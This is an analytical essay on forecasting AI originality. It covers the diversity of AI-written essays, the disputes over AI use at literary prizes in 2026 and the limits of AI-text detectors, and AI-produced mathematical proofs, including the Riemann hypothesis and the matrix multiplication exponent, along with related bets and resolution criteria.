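The simplest remedy is to ask for variety. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write several essays at once and to vary their claims, support and structure as widely as possible, the share of unique arguments rose sharply, to 45 percent for GPT, 58 percent for Claude and 82 percent for Gemini. Only Gemini exceeded the human figure of 65 percent.

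However, a typical model still found only about half of the arguments that people had made. All five models together found 74 percent, including nearly every argument that several people had made but only 68 percent of those that just one person had made. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models now argued for better education about hand washing, but only one made the argument about religious purification.

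Kim and colleagues also gave the models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography. When the same model wrote as different people, 18 percent of its supporting points were unique on average, still far below the 41 percent for human writers. This suggests that the models' points are less varied for reasons beyond a lack of personal background. However, a short biography leaves out most of what a person knows, so a lack of background could still be the whole explanation.

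In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and others proposed another method, called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. They found that this made creative writing roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. Because the method only changes the prompt, the result suggests that preference training leaves much of a model's range intact and mainly changes which answers it gives first.

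*LLM Review* (2026) adapts academic peer review to fiction writing. Several models write science fiction stories, comment on one another's drafts, and revise their own without seeing the other revisions, so that they don't all copy the same improvements. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on aspects such as character depth. Those scores are weak evidence that human readers would find the stories more original, because people and AI judges rated stories so differently in the blind test with 11 aspects.

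Other researchers have tried to improve the reward models used to judge writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models were much worse at predicting when people would prefer a human story to an AI one than at predicting which of two AI stories they would prefer. A reward model trained on better examples of human preferences did better. Developers could use it to train a model to write, which would help if poor reward models are the reason AI writing is weak.

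Fine-tuning on a single author has produced the clearest improvement with expert readers, who went from rejecting AI prose to slightly preferring it. But it also replaces one narrow range of styles with another, because a model trained only to write like Rushdie will write about every subject in the same voice. Since the researchers supplied the content of each passage, their experiment could not show whether fine-tuning improves a model's ideas.

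### The best essay out of a thousand

Argument collapse doesn't rule out AI writing an excellent essay. The statistics measure how similar essays are to one another, while a talk needs only one good idea. An answer could be brilliant even if five models all gave it. Kim and colleagues warn that they measured diversity, not quality, and that a more distinctive argument isn't necessarily better.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 essays, of which 980 make familiar arguments and 20 make good new ones. Anyone who reads five or ten will probably find the model dull. But someone who could pick out the 20 would have more good ideas than most people have in a year.

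The hard part is selecting the essays with new ideas. Suppose 20 of 1,000 essays are new and the rest are familiar. A selector that favors common arguments, as most of the automatic evaluators did, might pass 10 percent of the familiar essays but only 5 percent of the new ones. It would then pass 98 familiar essays and 1 new one, reducing the share of new ideas from 2 percent to about 1 percent. Generating more essays would not fix this. A forecaster who expects AI to produce an admired talk soon therefore needs a reason to think that models will become good at judging ideas, or that people will do the selecting.

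The blind tests of prose compared how well passages were written, so a preference for the AI's writing isn't evidence of original thought. In the test with trained writers, the events of each passage came from a published author. In the New York Times quiz, the AI wrote its own version of something a person had already written. The results do suggest that writing quality is a small obstacle to an AI producing a praised three-minute talk, since such a talk is about 450 words long, the same as the longest excerpts in the first experiment.

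Researchers could use the essays from the debates for a better test. When Kim and colleagues asked for variety, between 40 and 52 percent of each model's arguments matched none from the human contributors, which amounts to more than 2,000 essays. In one, the model argued that Americans are not too obsessed with cleanliness but dangerously inconsistent about it, with different habits in private and in public. This is the kind of argument Davis considered interesting, because it contradicts an assumption behind the question. Researchers could mix the unmatched AI arguments with those that only one person had made, have one editor rewrite them all in the same plain style, and ask specialists to rate how new and how important each one is. If the specialists gave their highest marks to human arguments almost every time, the extra variety would add few valuable ideas. If a fair number of the top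 marks went to AI arguments, the models would already be producing ideas worth a talk, and the remaining problem would be finding them.

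## The literary prize disputes of 2026

A forecaster could ask when an AI-written work will win a major literary prize, but people may disagree about whether one has. The question is appealing because prize judges compare new works on merit and read them whole, whereas most researchers' blind tests used short passages. But on one reading an AI-written work had already won by 2021, and in 2026 disputes over several books and stories showed how hard it can be to find out how someone wrote them.

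### Winners who disclosed their use of AI

Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* collects more than twenty cases of awards to works that AI wrote, helped to write or may have helped to write. In 2021, for example, a collection by "Liza Gennart" won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry. Gennart was a version of GPT-2 that Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák had trained on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected and lightly edited its poems. GPT-2 could seldom write a coherent page of prose, but poems can be short, and the editors could discard the failures. The prize is decent evidence that the model sometimes produced lines people admired, but not that it could identify those lines itself.

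In 2023 Shen Yang had AI produce a story's title, prose, illustrations and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The story won second prize in a Chinese science fiction contest whose organiser had invited the experiment without telling the judges. Prize juries have rarely judged AI fiction blind like this. However, 18 stories shared second prize, and 90 of the roughly 200 entries won an award.

Rie Kudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's best-known literary awards, in 2024. Kudan first guessed that about 5 percent of the book involved ChatGPT, then put it at about one page out of 143, or 0.7 percent. She had consulted ChatGPT's output for the replies an AI gives in the story. She kept the prize. Her two estimates differ by a factor of seven, so a forecast that depends on the percentage of AI text in a work needs better evidence than an author's estimate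 from memory.

AI produced a much larger share of the Japanese web novel *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, which in 2025 won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a fantasy contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. The author said that generative AI had made a large majority of the novel. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation and changed its rules, but Yu found no report that it had formally withdrawn the awards. This is the best disclosed case of AI fiction pleasing both judges and ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence of originality, because web fantasy often follows familiar formulas.

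The Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for short stories, allows the use of AI. Its organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 award, or 23 percent, as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If the judges had drawn four winners at random, the chance that at least three would be AI-assisted would have been about 4 percent. AI may have improved the stories, but the writers who used it may also have been more skilled or more committed.

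The three winners used AI in very different ways. *Genome Tower*, which won the top prize, apparently used it only to invent the name of a disease. En Shijima described the work as closer to "choosing" than "writing". Rino Takinouchi started from material ChatGPT produced, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and gave the story a new title and ending. A forecaster who saw only the organisers' total could not distinguish between these uses.

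In these disputes, the winner of the most famous prize disclosed the smallest share of AI use. Philippe Jaenada won the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, on 3 November 2026 for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, a book about the unsolved murder of a young woman in 1949. The next day he told a radio interviewer that he had used ChatGPT, which led to headlines such as Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026).

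According to Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026), Jaenada had asked two chatbots whether a woman's long hair or the Paris pavement would dry faster on a mild night, and found their contradictory answers absurdly precise. He had also used AI to research whether a corpse's fingers wrinkle in hot water, and had hidden half a sentence by AI in the text as a game. Dozens of readers sent him guesses, all wrong. He then revealed the sentence, which says roughly that believing costs nothing but doesn't put bread on the table either. He said the AI's part was ten words long, and the second half of the French sentence has exactly ten words, so the AI probably wrote the punchline.

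The question "Will a novel containing AI-generated text win the Prix Goncourt by 2030?" should therefore resolve yes, on the strength of ten words.

### The disputed cases

In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had received 7,806 entries. Readers soon claimed that his story, "The Serpent in the Grove", had features typical of AI writing, and posted results from AI detectors. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, decided not to use detectors because it considered their results inconsistent. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), the foundation examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that none of the winners had used AI to create their stories. It then gave Nazir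 the overall prize.

Nazir said he wrote six or seven drafts and often dictated to his phone. Because he could work with only a few lines at a time, he refined each one before going on. Working this way could well produce the even polish that some readers take as a sign of AI. During the dispute, Granta magazine ended its long-standing partnership to publish the prize's winners.

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with the story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI.

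The Caine Prize reviewed the case for a month, interviewing the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the drafts, four Word documents from before the final submission that represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Other records showed the story developing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and on 11 November the trustees confirmed the award. Kundizeza said he was "relieved" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

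The case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, remains unresolved. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, about a Haitian refugee's journey to Quebec, won a prize from the French bookseller Fnac and reached the Goncourt longlist. In September an anonymous social media account claimed that Pangram had identified excerpts as almost entirely AI-written. The Académie Goncourt, which awards the prize, removed the novel from its list. Schwartz (2026), in *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt*, reports that the Académie cited plagiarism in the author's work as well as analyses pointing to a very large AI contribution. Orélien has apologised for plagiarism in some of his early texts, but maintains that no machine generated a sentence of the novel and that he used AI only for research.

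With the support of his Quebec publisher, Boréal, Orélien began compiling a record of how he had written the book, but he later decided to stop. Boréal then ordered an outside analysis of the manuscript's versions, which found "AI markers". On 21 October, Boréal cut ties with him and said it would not reprint the novel. According to MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence* (2026), Boréal also said it still did not know how much AI had contributed and would probably never have "a definitive answer".

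A question about whether he had "used AI" would resolve yes based on his own account of his research, but this evidence doesn't justify a yes on whether AI had written most of the novel.

### What detectors can show

A detector such as Pangram is an AI model trained on texts from people and from language models. It estimates which group a new text resembles more closely. This is a statistical estimate based on wording, without any information about how the author worked.

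Even when a detector makes few errors, the reliability of its flags depends on what share of the entries AI wrote, which nobody knows. Suppose a detector catches every AI story but also flags 1 percent of human ones. If AI wrote 1 percent of the Commonwealth Prize's 7,806 entries, the detector would flag about 78 AI stories and 77 human ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 20 percent of the entries, the detector would flag about 1,560 AI stories and 62 human ones, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be wrong.

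The Atlantic strengthened its case by telling NPR that the detector had rated all 25 previous Caine Prize winners as fully human. This check is useful because those stories came from the same prize and many were by writers from the same region, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flagged 11 percent of such stories would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of clearing 25 in a row. If the detector's training data included some of those stories, they would also have been easier to classify than a new one.

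Detectors miss AI writing too. Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned models' imitations of famous authors, so a clean score doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. Detectors also can't show whether a novelist who wrote every sentence herself took the plot from a chatbot.

### The dispute over bias

According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were non-white. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the pattern racism. Others ask whether the software is biased or people are biased in what they choose to scan.

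A Stanford study in 2023 found that many detectors often mistook writing by non-native English speakers for AI text. Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. But the study came before Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such false positives.

That is reassuring about people who learned English as a foreign language, but it doesn't show that detectors are accurate on the writing in these disputes. Trinidadian English is a native variety, and many Zimbabwean authors have read and written English since childhood. A detector could do well on students' essays and still misjudge literary prose from Harare or Port of Spain. Orélien's novel is in French, so studies of English are weak evidence about it. A better test would run the detector on several hundred stories that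 African and Caribbean magazines published before 2020, when no model could have written them, and compare its error rate with the rate for British and American stories from the same period. The stories would have to be absent from the detector's training data.

People can also use an unbiased detector in a biased way. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of stories, regardless of the author's race. If suspicious readers scan 1,000 stories by Black writers and 100 by white writers, they will falsely accuse about ten Black writers and one white writer. Prize organisers could avoid this by checking every shortlisted story or none.

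### What drafts can show

An investigator can see from dated drafts whether a text developed gradually or thousands of finished words appeared at once, and can ask the author about changes, such as why a scene moved. A person who had taken the story from a chatbot would have to fake the drafts and answer these questions convincingly.

No evidence can prove that a living writer didn't use AI. Even drafts can't, because anyone can retype text from another screen. Requiring such proof is therefore useless, but when reviewers have examined drafts and interviewed the author, their conclusion deserves more weight than a score based on the published text. Organisers have an interest in clearing their own winners, which is a good reason to hire an outside investigator, as the Caine Prize did for the drafts. On the evidence available, a forecaster should count the stories by Nazir and Kundizeza as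 written by people.

Missing drafts prove much less, because some writers keep overwriting one file, work on paper or lose an old laptop. MTL Blog's *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations* (2026) reports that Boréal received Orélien's manuscript in September 2025 and could not verify how he had worked before then. Orélien says he finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. A reliably dated copy would be strong evidence that he wrote that version, since no language model at that time could write a coherent novel. It would not show how the text changed afterwards. Orélien said he had nothing to prove to his accusers, and his decision to stop compiling evidence is not proof of anything.

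Traces of AI in a file are also hard to interpret, because they might come from a model that wrote whole chapters or from one that corrected the spelling. News reports can leave out this distinction. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026) reported that Boréal had "confirmed" the use of AI in the writing process, but not that the publisher did not know how much AI was used.

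### The Prix Pascal

On the day Boréal dropped Orélien, the French technology entrepreneurs Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentré announced a prize for fiction written with AI. Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) called the timing "problematic, to say the least". The founders described the prize as the first literary prize for books written with AI. At least one earlier contest, at the University of California, Santa Barbara in 2024, had welcomed AI-written and hybrid stories and required entrants to document their process.

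Entrants to the Prix Pascal (2026) submit three things together:

- a "seed" of about 4,000 characters that sets out the idea
- an unpublished manuscript in French of 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, without the author's name
- a technical file that declares the language model and the prompt or AI agents

The seed becomes public if the book wins and the author agrees. Five jurors choose the winner, and authors can use any model.

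The prize is also unusual in asking for ideas. A book must be useful, sound a warning, or help in an original way with an ecological, social or ethical problem. Winning it would therefore be closer to giving an admired talk than winning most fiction prizes would be. But the Prix Pascal manifesto states that AI's ability to write a text "proves nothing", and that the prize rewards what an author achieves beyond it. The jury will therefore judge what a person did with a model, not what the model could do unaided.

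Entries closed on 30 November 2026. The website listed the ceremony for early December, but the founders told AFP it would be in mid-December. By 5 December they did not appear to have announced a winner. The schedule was very tight because the ten finalists were also due to be chosen by the end of November, according to the website. If 100 people entered, a juror reading 250 words a minute would need about 330 hours to read every manuscript once.

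The best argument for such a prize is that it gives authors a reason to disclose how they used AI. Elsewhere, authors who admit using it risk lower ratings, a cancelled book or a ban. If the Prix Pascal published its technical files, readers would also have a set of documented books to study. Other people could give a winning seed to the same model several times and see how good the results were without further help from the author. If the results were nearly as good as the winning book, the model would deserve most of the credit.

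The required files probably contain too little for a full account of who did what. A prompt and a model's name don't show how many drafts the author rejected or which chapters she rewrote. By contrast, in its *Draft rules preview* for a small planned award, In Silico Awards asks for the tools, prompts, drafts, revisions and human decisions behind each work.

A prize for AI writing also reverses the usual temptation to cheat, because a novelist could write the best chapters herself and credit them to the model. Since every entrant must use AI, winning can't show that AI-assisted books are as good as other books. The answer to a forecasting question about whether an AI co-written novel will win a French literary prize would mostly depend on whether the organisers complete their first season.

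### Writing a prize criterion

The disclosed cases give different answers to two questions that sound similar.

| Winning work | AI's reported share | Does it contain AI text? | Did AI write most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennart's poems, 2021 | Nearly all, after human selection | Yes | Yes |
| Shen Yang's story, 2023 | All the prose, over 66 rounds of prompting | Yes | Yes |
| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, 2024 | About one page in 143 | Yes | No |
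| AlphaPolis fantasy novel, 2025 | A large majority | Yes | Yes |
| *Genome Tower*, 2026 | Apparently one invented name | Barely | No |
| Takinouchi's story, 2026 | Initial material, then heavy rewriting | Probably | Unclear |
| *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, 2026 | Ten words | Yes | No |

A criterion therefore has to limit the human share of the work, and counting words is not enough to measure that share. If ChatGPT writes 5,000 words and the author keeps 2,000 of them in a 5,000-word story, AI's share of the text is 40 percent, even if ChatGPT also generated the whole plot. A person who picks the best of many drafts also contributes to the work without adding any words. The criterion needs separate limits on how much outlining, editing and choosing a person can do.

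The forecasting question also has to specify whose disclosure counts and how long to wait for it. Many established prizes are rewriting their rules to exclude AI, and from 2027 the Caine Prize will require declarations about AI for every story that publishers submit. An author who wins such a prize with an AI novel would have to hide its origin, so the evidence may emerge years later or never. A forecast with a 2030 deadline could accept awards made by then and allow two more years for the author to release the records. If the origin is still disputed after that, the question should resolve no. An accusation or a detector score should never be enough to resolve it yes, because either may be wrong and the forecasting site would be publicly declaring a named person a cheat.

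The forecast needs a separate clause for revoked prizes, because whether a work should count depends on why its prize was withdrawn. If organisers withdraw a prize only because their rules banned AI, the work should still count, since the judges admired it. If they withdraw it for plagiarism, the work may not have been new. If a person turns out to have secretly written the work, the AI deserves no credit. The clause should also cover partial penalties, as when AlphaPolis cancelled a book but apparently left its award in place.

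With these points settled, a criterion might read:

> By 31 December 2030, a prize on the attached list, open to works that people write without AI, gives its top award to a work in which AI generated at least 95 percent of the words. People may supply a prompt of up to 500 words, choose among ten complete drafts and correct spelling, but may not outline or rewrite the work. By 31 December 2032, the author must release the full records and an independent reviewer must confirm them. If the award is revoked only because of a ban on AI, the result does not change.

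None of the winners in the table clearly meets this standard. Gennart's editors selected too much, Shen used 66 rounds of prompts, and the AlphaPolis author disclosed only that AI wrote a "large majority" of the work. The list of prizes matters as much as the limits. If it includes only prizes that ban AI, forecasters will mainly be predicting whether someone cheats and then confesses. The Hoshi award would be a better choice because AI-assisted stories compete there openly against stories that people wrote alone.

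## New ideas in mathematics and philosophy

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to score forecasts about new ideas, because a computer can check a proof line by line, whoever wrote it. By contrast, nobody can prove that a novel is good, and Boréal may never find out how much of Orélien's novel AI wrote. In 2026, AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters had expected.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

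In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, published ten predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas: video games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of completing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of completing each harder one.

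The easier task in mathematics was to solve the hardest problem in that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The harder one was to write from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

In August, Cotra scored the predictions in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, so she was ready to count the paper as done too. But several people told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. She decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", but added in a footnote that it might not literally come true by the end of the year, "given how poor AI agents' writing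 still is".

AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast. In other areas, AI had finished two Pokémon games but was far from being able to organise a wedding. Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

Cotra expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. By mid-August it had probably managed three of the easier ones and, if the paper counts, one of the harder ones. The final total could still match her forecast, so the evidence for faster progress is mainly that AI did some of the tasks so early. Cotra also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. A talk with good ideas is hard to specify, so early success on her tasks doesn't by itself justify moving the forecast for such a talk earlier by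 the same proportion.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width and height of both grids multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for which doubling them multiplies the work by only seven. If the work for grids of n rows and columns grows in proportion to n^ω, doubling n multiplies the work by 2^ω. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest ω that any method can approach.

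By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the number of operations by about 5.2. Many of them expected the true value to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). It can't be lower than 2, because the product of two n × n matrices contains n² numbers.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, a factor of about 4.8. On 24 November it released another, showing that no method can do better. The November proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate proof shows is possible, so the faster method can't exist.

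The result would count as interesting on Davis's account, because it denies something many specialists had assumed. There is also good evidence that the October proof contained an idea people could use. Maier reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and that three other mathematicians extended the result to every number system in which the question makes sense. The three also showed that this kind of argument cannot give an exponent below 9/4. Before the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) published a guide for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

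The November paper is 111 pages long, and specialists had said little in public about its ideas by the end of that month. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians found that one of the paper's intermediate steps solved another old problem, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI may therefore not have fully understood the paper it published.

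### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by imagining that each number x has an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to n never differs from the expected total by much more than √n.

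For example, adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives about 78,627 expected primes. The actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis while working with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

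The conclusion surprised nobody, because mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades. They wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would contain. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March that people prized such problems partly because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or that someone would have to find an unknown connection between two existing areas.

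Nobody yet knows whether Claude's proof contains ideas of that kind. Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At two minutes a page, a mathematician reading eight hours a day would need almost three years to finish it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

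Mathematicians may learn more from a separate proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on without AI. He had shown other mathematicians a draft of about 900 pages before Alpöge's announcement. The draft is unfinished and may contain mistakes, but it is short enough to study.

It is also unclear how much credit belongs to Alpöge, a professional mathematician who worked with the model. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its president told the BBC it had not decided who should get the money, because the rules predate AI (AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*).

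### How far off the forecasts were

Few people expected the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2025, Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of it was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a comment reposted by the programmer Willison (2025). In August 2026, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that a solution was no closer than a week earlier. Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove the hypothesis in 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, noted that one week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035 (Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

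Williams reports a more careful forecast by "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, they gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so this forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. Litt's remark also reasonably described what anyone could foresee in 2025.

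At least one forecaster was too optimistic. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's early reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly scored this as false, but the first AI solution came about nine months after his deadline. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong would hide that he was much closer than Tao, whose guess for the Riemann hypothesis was 24 years too late.

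Simon and Newell's prediction of an important new theorem was also judged wrong in 1967, when its ten-year deadline passed, and took decades more to come true. McLau's prediction came true in months, so a forecaster who multiplied every optimistic deadline by four, based on the early record, would have done badly here.

### Ideas that mathematicians could use

Most of the year's new mathematics came in one batch on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9 percent. OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 fully solved, and about 42 percent of the papers came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others.

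One of the papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If they did, the primes would behave very strangely in some ways. Mathematicians then competed to find the simplest version of the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Ben Green of Oxford developed a version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and Tao called it "particularly elegant". Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used AI models to help reduce the proof to three pages.

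This is much better evidence of an illuminating idea than we have so far from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists could understand the idea, restate it and disagree about the best way to present it. Andrew Granville, who had spent decades on the problem, found it "quite emotional" to see the proof. Number theorists would very likely enjoy a good talk about it.

The original paper was less useful to them as a piece of writing. Bryce Kerr, who produced another simplified proof, told Quanta that he generally doesn't read AI papers. He asks an AI to explain the main new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. As with the chatbots that nostalgebraist's critics preferred to blogs, the explanation worked because the reader could steer it, whereas a speaker has to anticipate where listeners will get stuck.

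Some of the other proofs sound like original combinations, in Boden's terms, because the model applied a known technique to problems where nobody had thought to use it. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart" used this trick and cited his paper on it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative".

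Sauer wrote within days of the release, when many mathematicians were still in shock, and he knew that an AI had written the proofs. The excitement might have raised his opinion of them, just as it might lead an audience to give the first AI talk a standing ovation. Later use of an idea is more reliable evidence. In May, OpenAI had published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. As evidence of its quality, MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he would recommend it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that five papers had already built on it.

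OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much help the model had with most of the October results. But people had chosen the problems, and earlier mathematicians had usually explained why they mattered. This is a large contribution, because nobody has to persuade mathematicians that a question is interesting when they have already waited decades for the answer.

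### Two bets that depend on Daniel Litt

Litt has judged or agreed to judge two bets about AI and mathematics. The first is his own bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu staked $250 that AI would be able to produce *Annals*-quality number theory papers by March 2030, and Litt staked $750 that it would not. Litt therefore needed to be more than 75 percent confident to expect a profit.

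He added two clarifications to Besiroglu (2025) in the Manifold question about the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, so one lucky success would not normally be enough. But he told traders to expect the question to resolve yes if an AI "autonomously proves the Riemann hypothesis or something" before 2030.

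By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In April, traders on Manifold put the chance of a yes at 63 percent. Litt conceded in August based on a forecast, telling Be Giant that AI had still not met the terms but that he expected it to do so very soon.

The evidence has become much stronger since then. The proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros and the Riemann hypothesis are both in number theory, as the bet required, while the proof that Gowers admired was in geometry. A strict judge could still object that Alpöge helped with one and that OpenAI has not shown how much guidance its model usually received. Forecast scores based on the bet should use August 2026 as the date when Litt conceded and treat the date when AI met the terms as uncertain.

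Litt also told Be Giant that he had wrongly imagined that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. In August the models could do only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. They lacked many human skills but made up for them with other strengths, such as far more knowledge than any person has. Hofstadter had made a similar mistake when he assumed that a champion chess program would need general intelligence.

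Michael Druggan made the second bet with a person who posts as ludwigABAP. Druggan receives $1,000 if Litt says on 31 December 2030 that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research, and pays $1,000 if Litt says it has not. At even odds, Druggan needed to be only 50 percent confident of winning.

The bet is open for another four years, but Druggan has almost certainly won. The terms do not require AI to work alone, and a single interesting result is enough. Litt has already called the questions that OpenAI's model answered in August "pretty interesting", and described some of the models' work as high-quality. For Druggan to lose, Litt would have to decide by 2030 that neither this work nor anything after it was interesting. The main risk to Druggan is that Litt might refuse to give a verdict.

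Druggan's bet may be easier to settle because he and his opponent chose such a low standard and named one person to apply it, even though "interesting" is far vaguer than "Annals-quality".

### Rediscovering general relativity

Litt asked in February whether a language model could invent an important mathematical concept, make an interesting new definition or "ask the right question". Solving famous problems doesn't show that it can. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in 2025. He wanted a test of whether AI could come up with a new Riemann hypothesis rather than just prove an existing one, or whether it could discover relativity with the information Einstein had. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he thought this was "probably like 3-5 years away", or between 2028 and 2030.

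Hassabis has since proposed a specific version, in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The year is well chosen because an AI would have most of the ideas and evidence needed for general relativity, but nobody had yet combined them. By 1911 Einstein had realised that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, and had argued that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted.

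The test also avoids two of the problems with judging new ideas. Physicists already know that general relativity is an excellent theory, so nobody has to wait decades for a verdict. And if the training text contains nothing written after 1911, the AI can't have copied the answer. The idea would be new to the AI though not to us, which Boden calls psychological creativity.

In practice, it would be difficult to keep later knowledge out. A scanned book from 1905 might have a modern introduction, and a misdated article could mention curved space. There is also far less text from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data. The developers could also supply the hardest part of the idea, for example by asking the model to combine the geometry of curved spaces with Einstein's thoughts about acceleration.

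They would also need a rule about choosing among answers. Suppose the AI proposed 10,000 theories of gravity and one was general relativity. A physicist today could recognise it at once, which a physicist in 1911 could not have done. To show that it could have made the discovery, the AI would have to pick out that theory itself, perhaps by calculating Mercury's orbit under each one. Similarly, for a talk, the AI would have to choose one idea from many without knowing which the audience will later admire.

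Even a success would be one example from physics, where calculations and observations, such as those of Mercury's orbit, can eliminate bad theories. Philosophical ideas usually can't be tested against observations like these.

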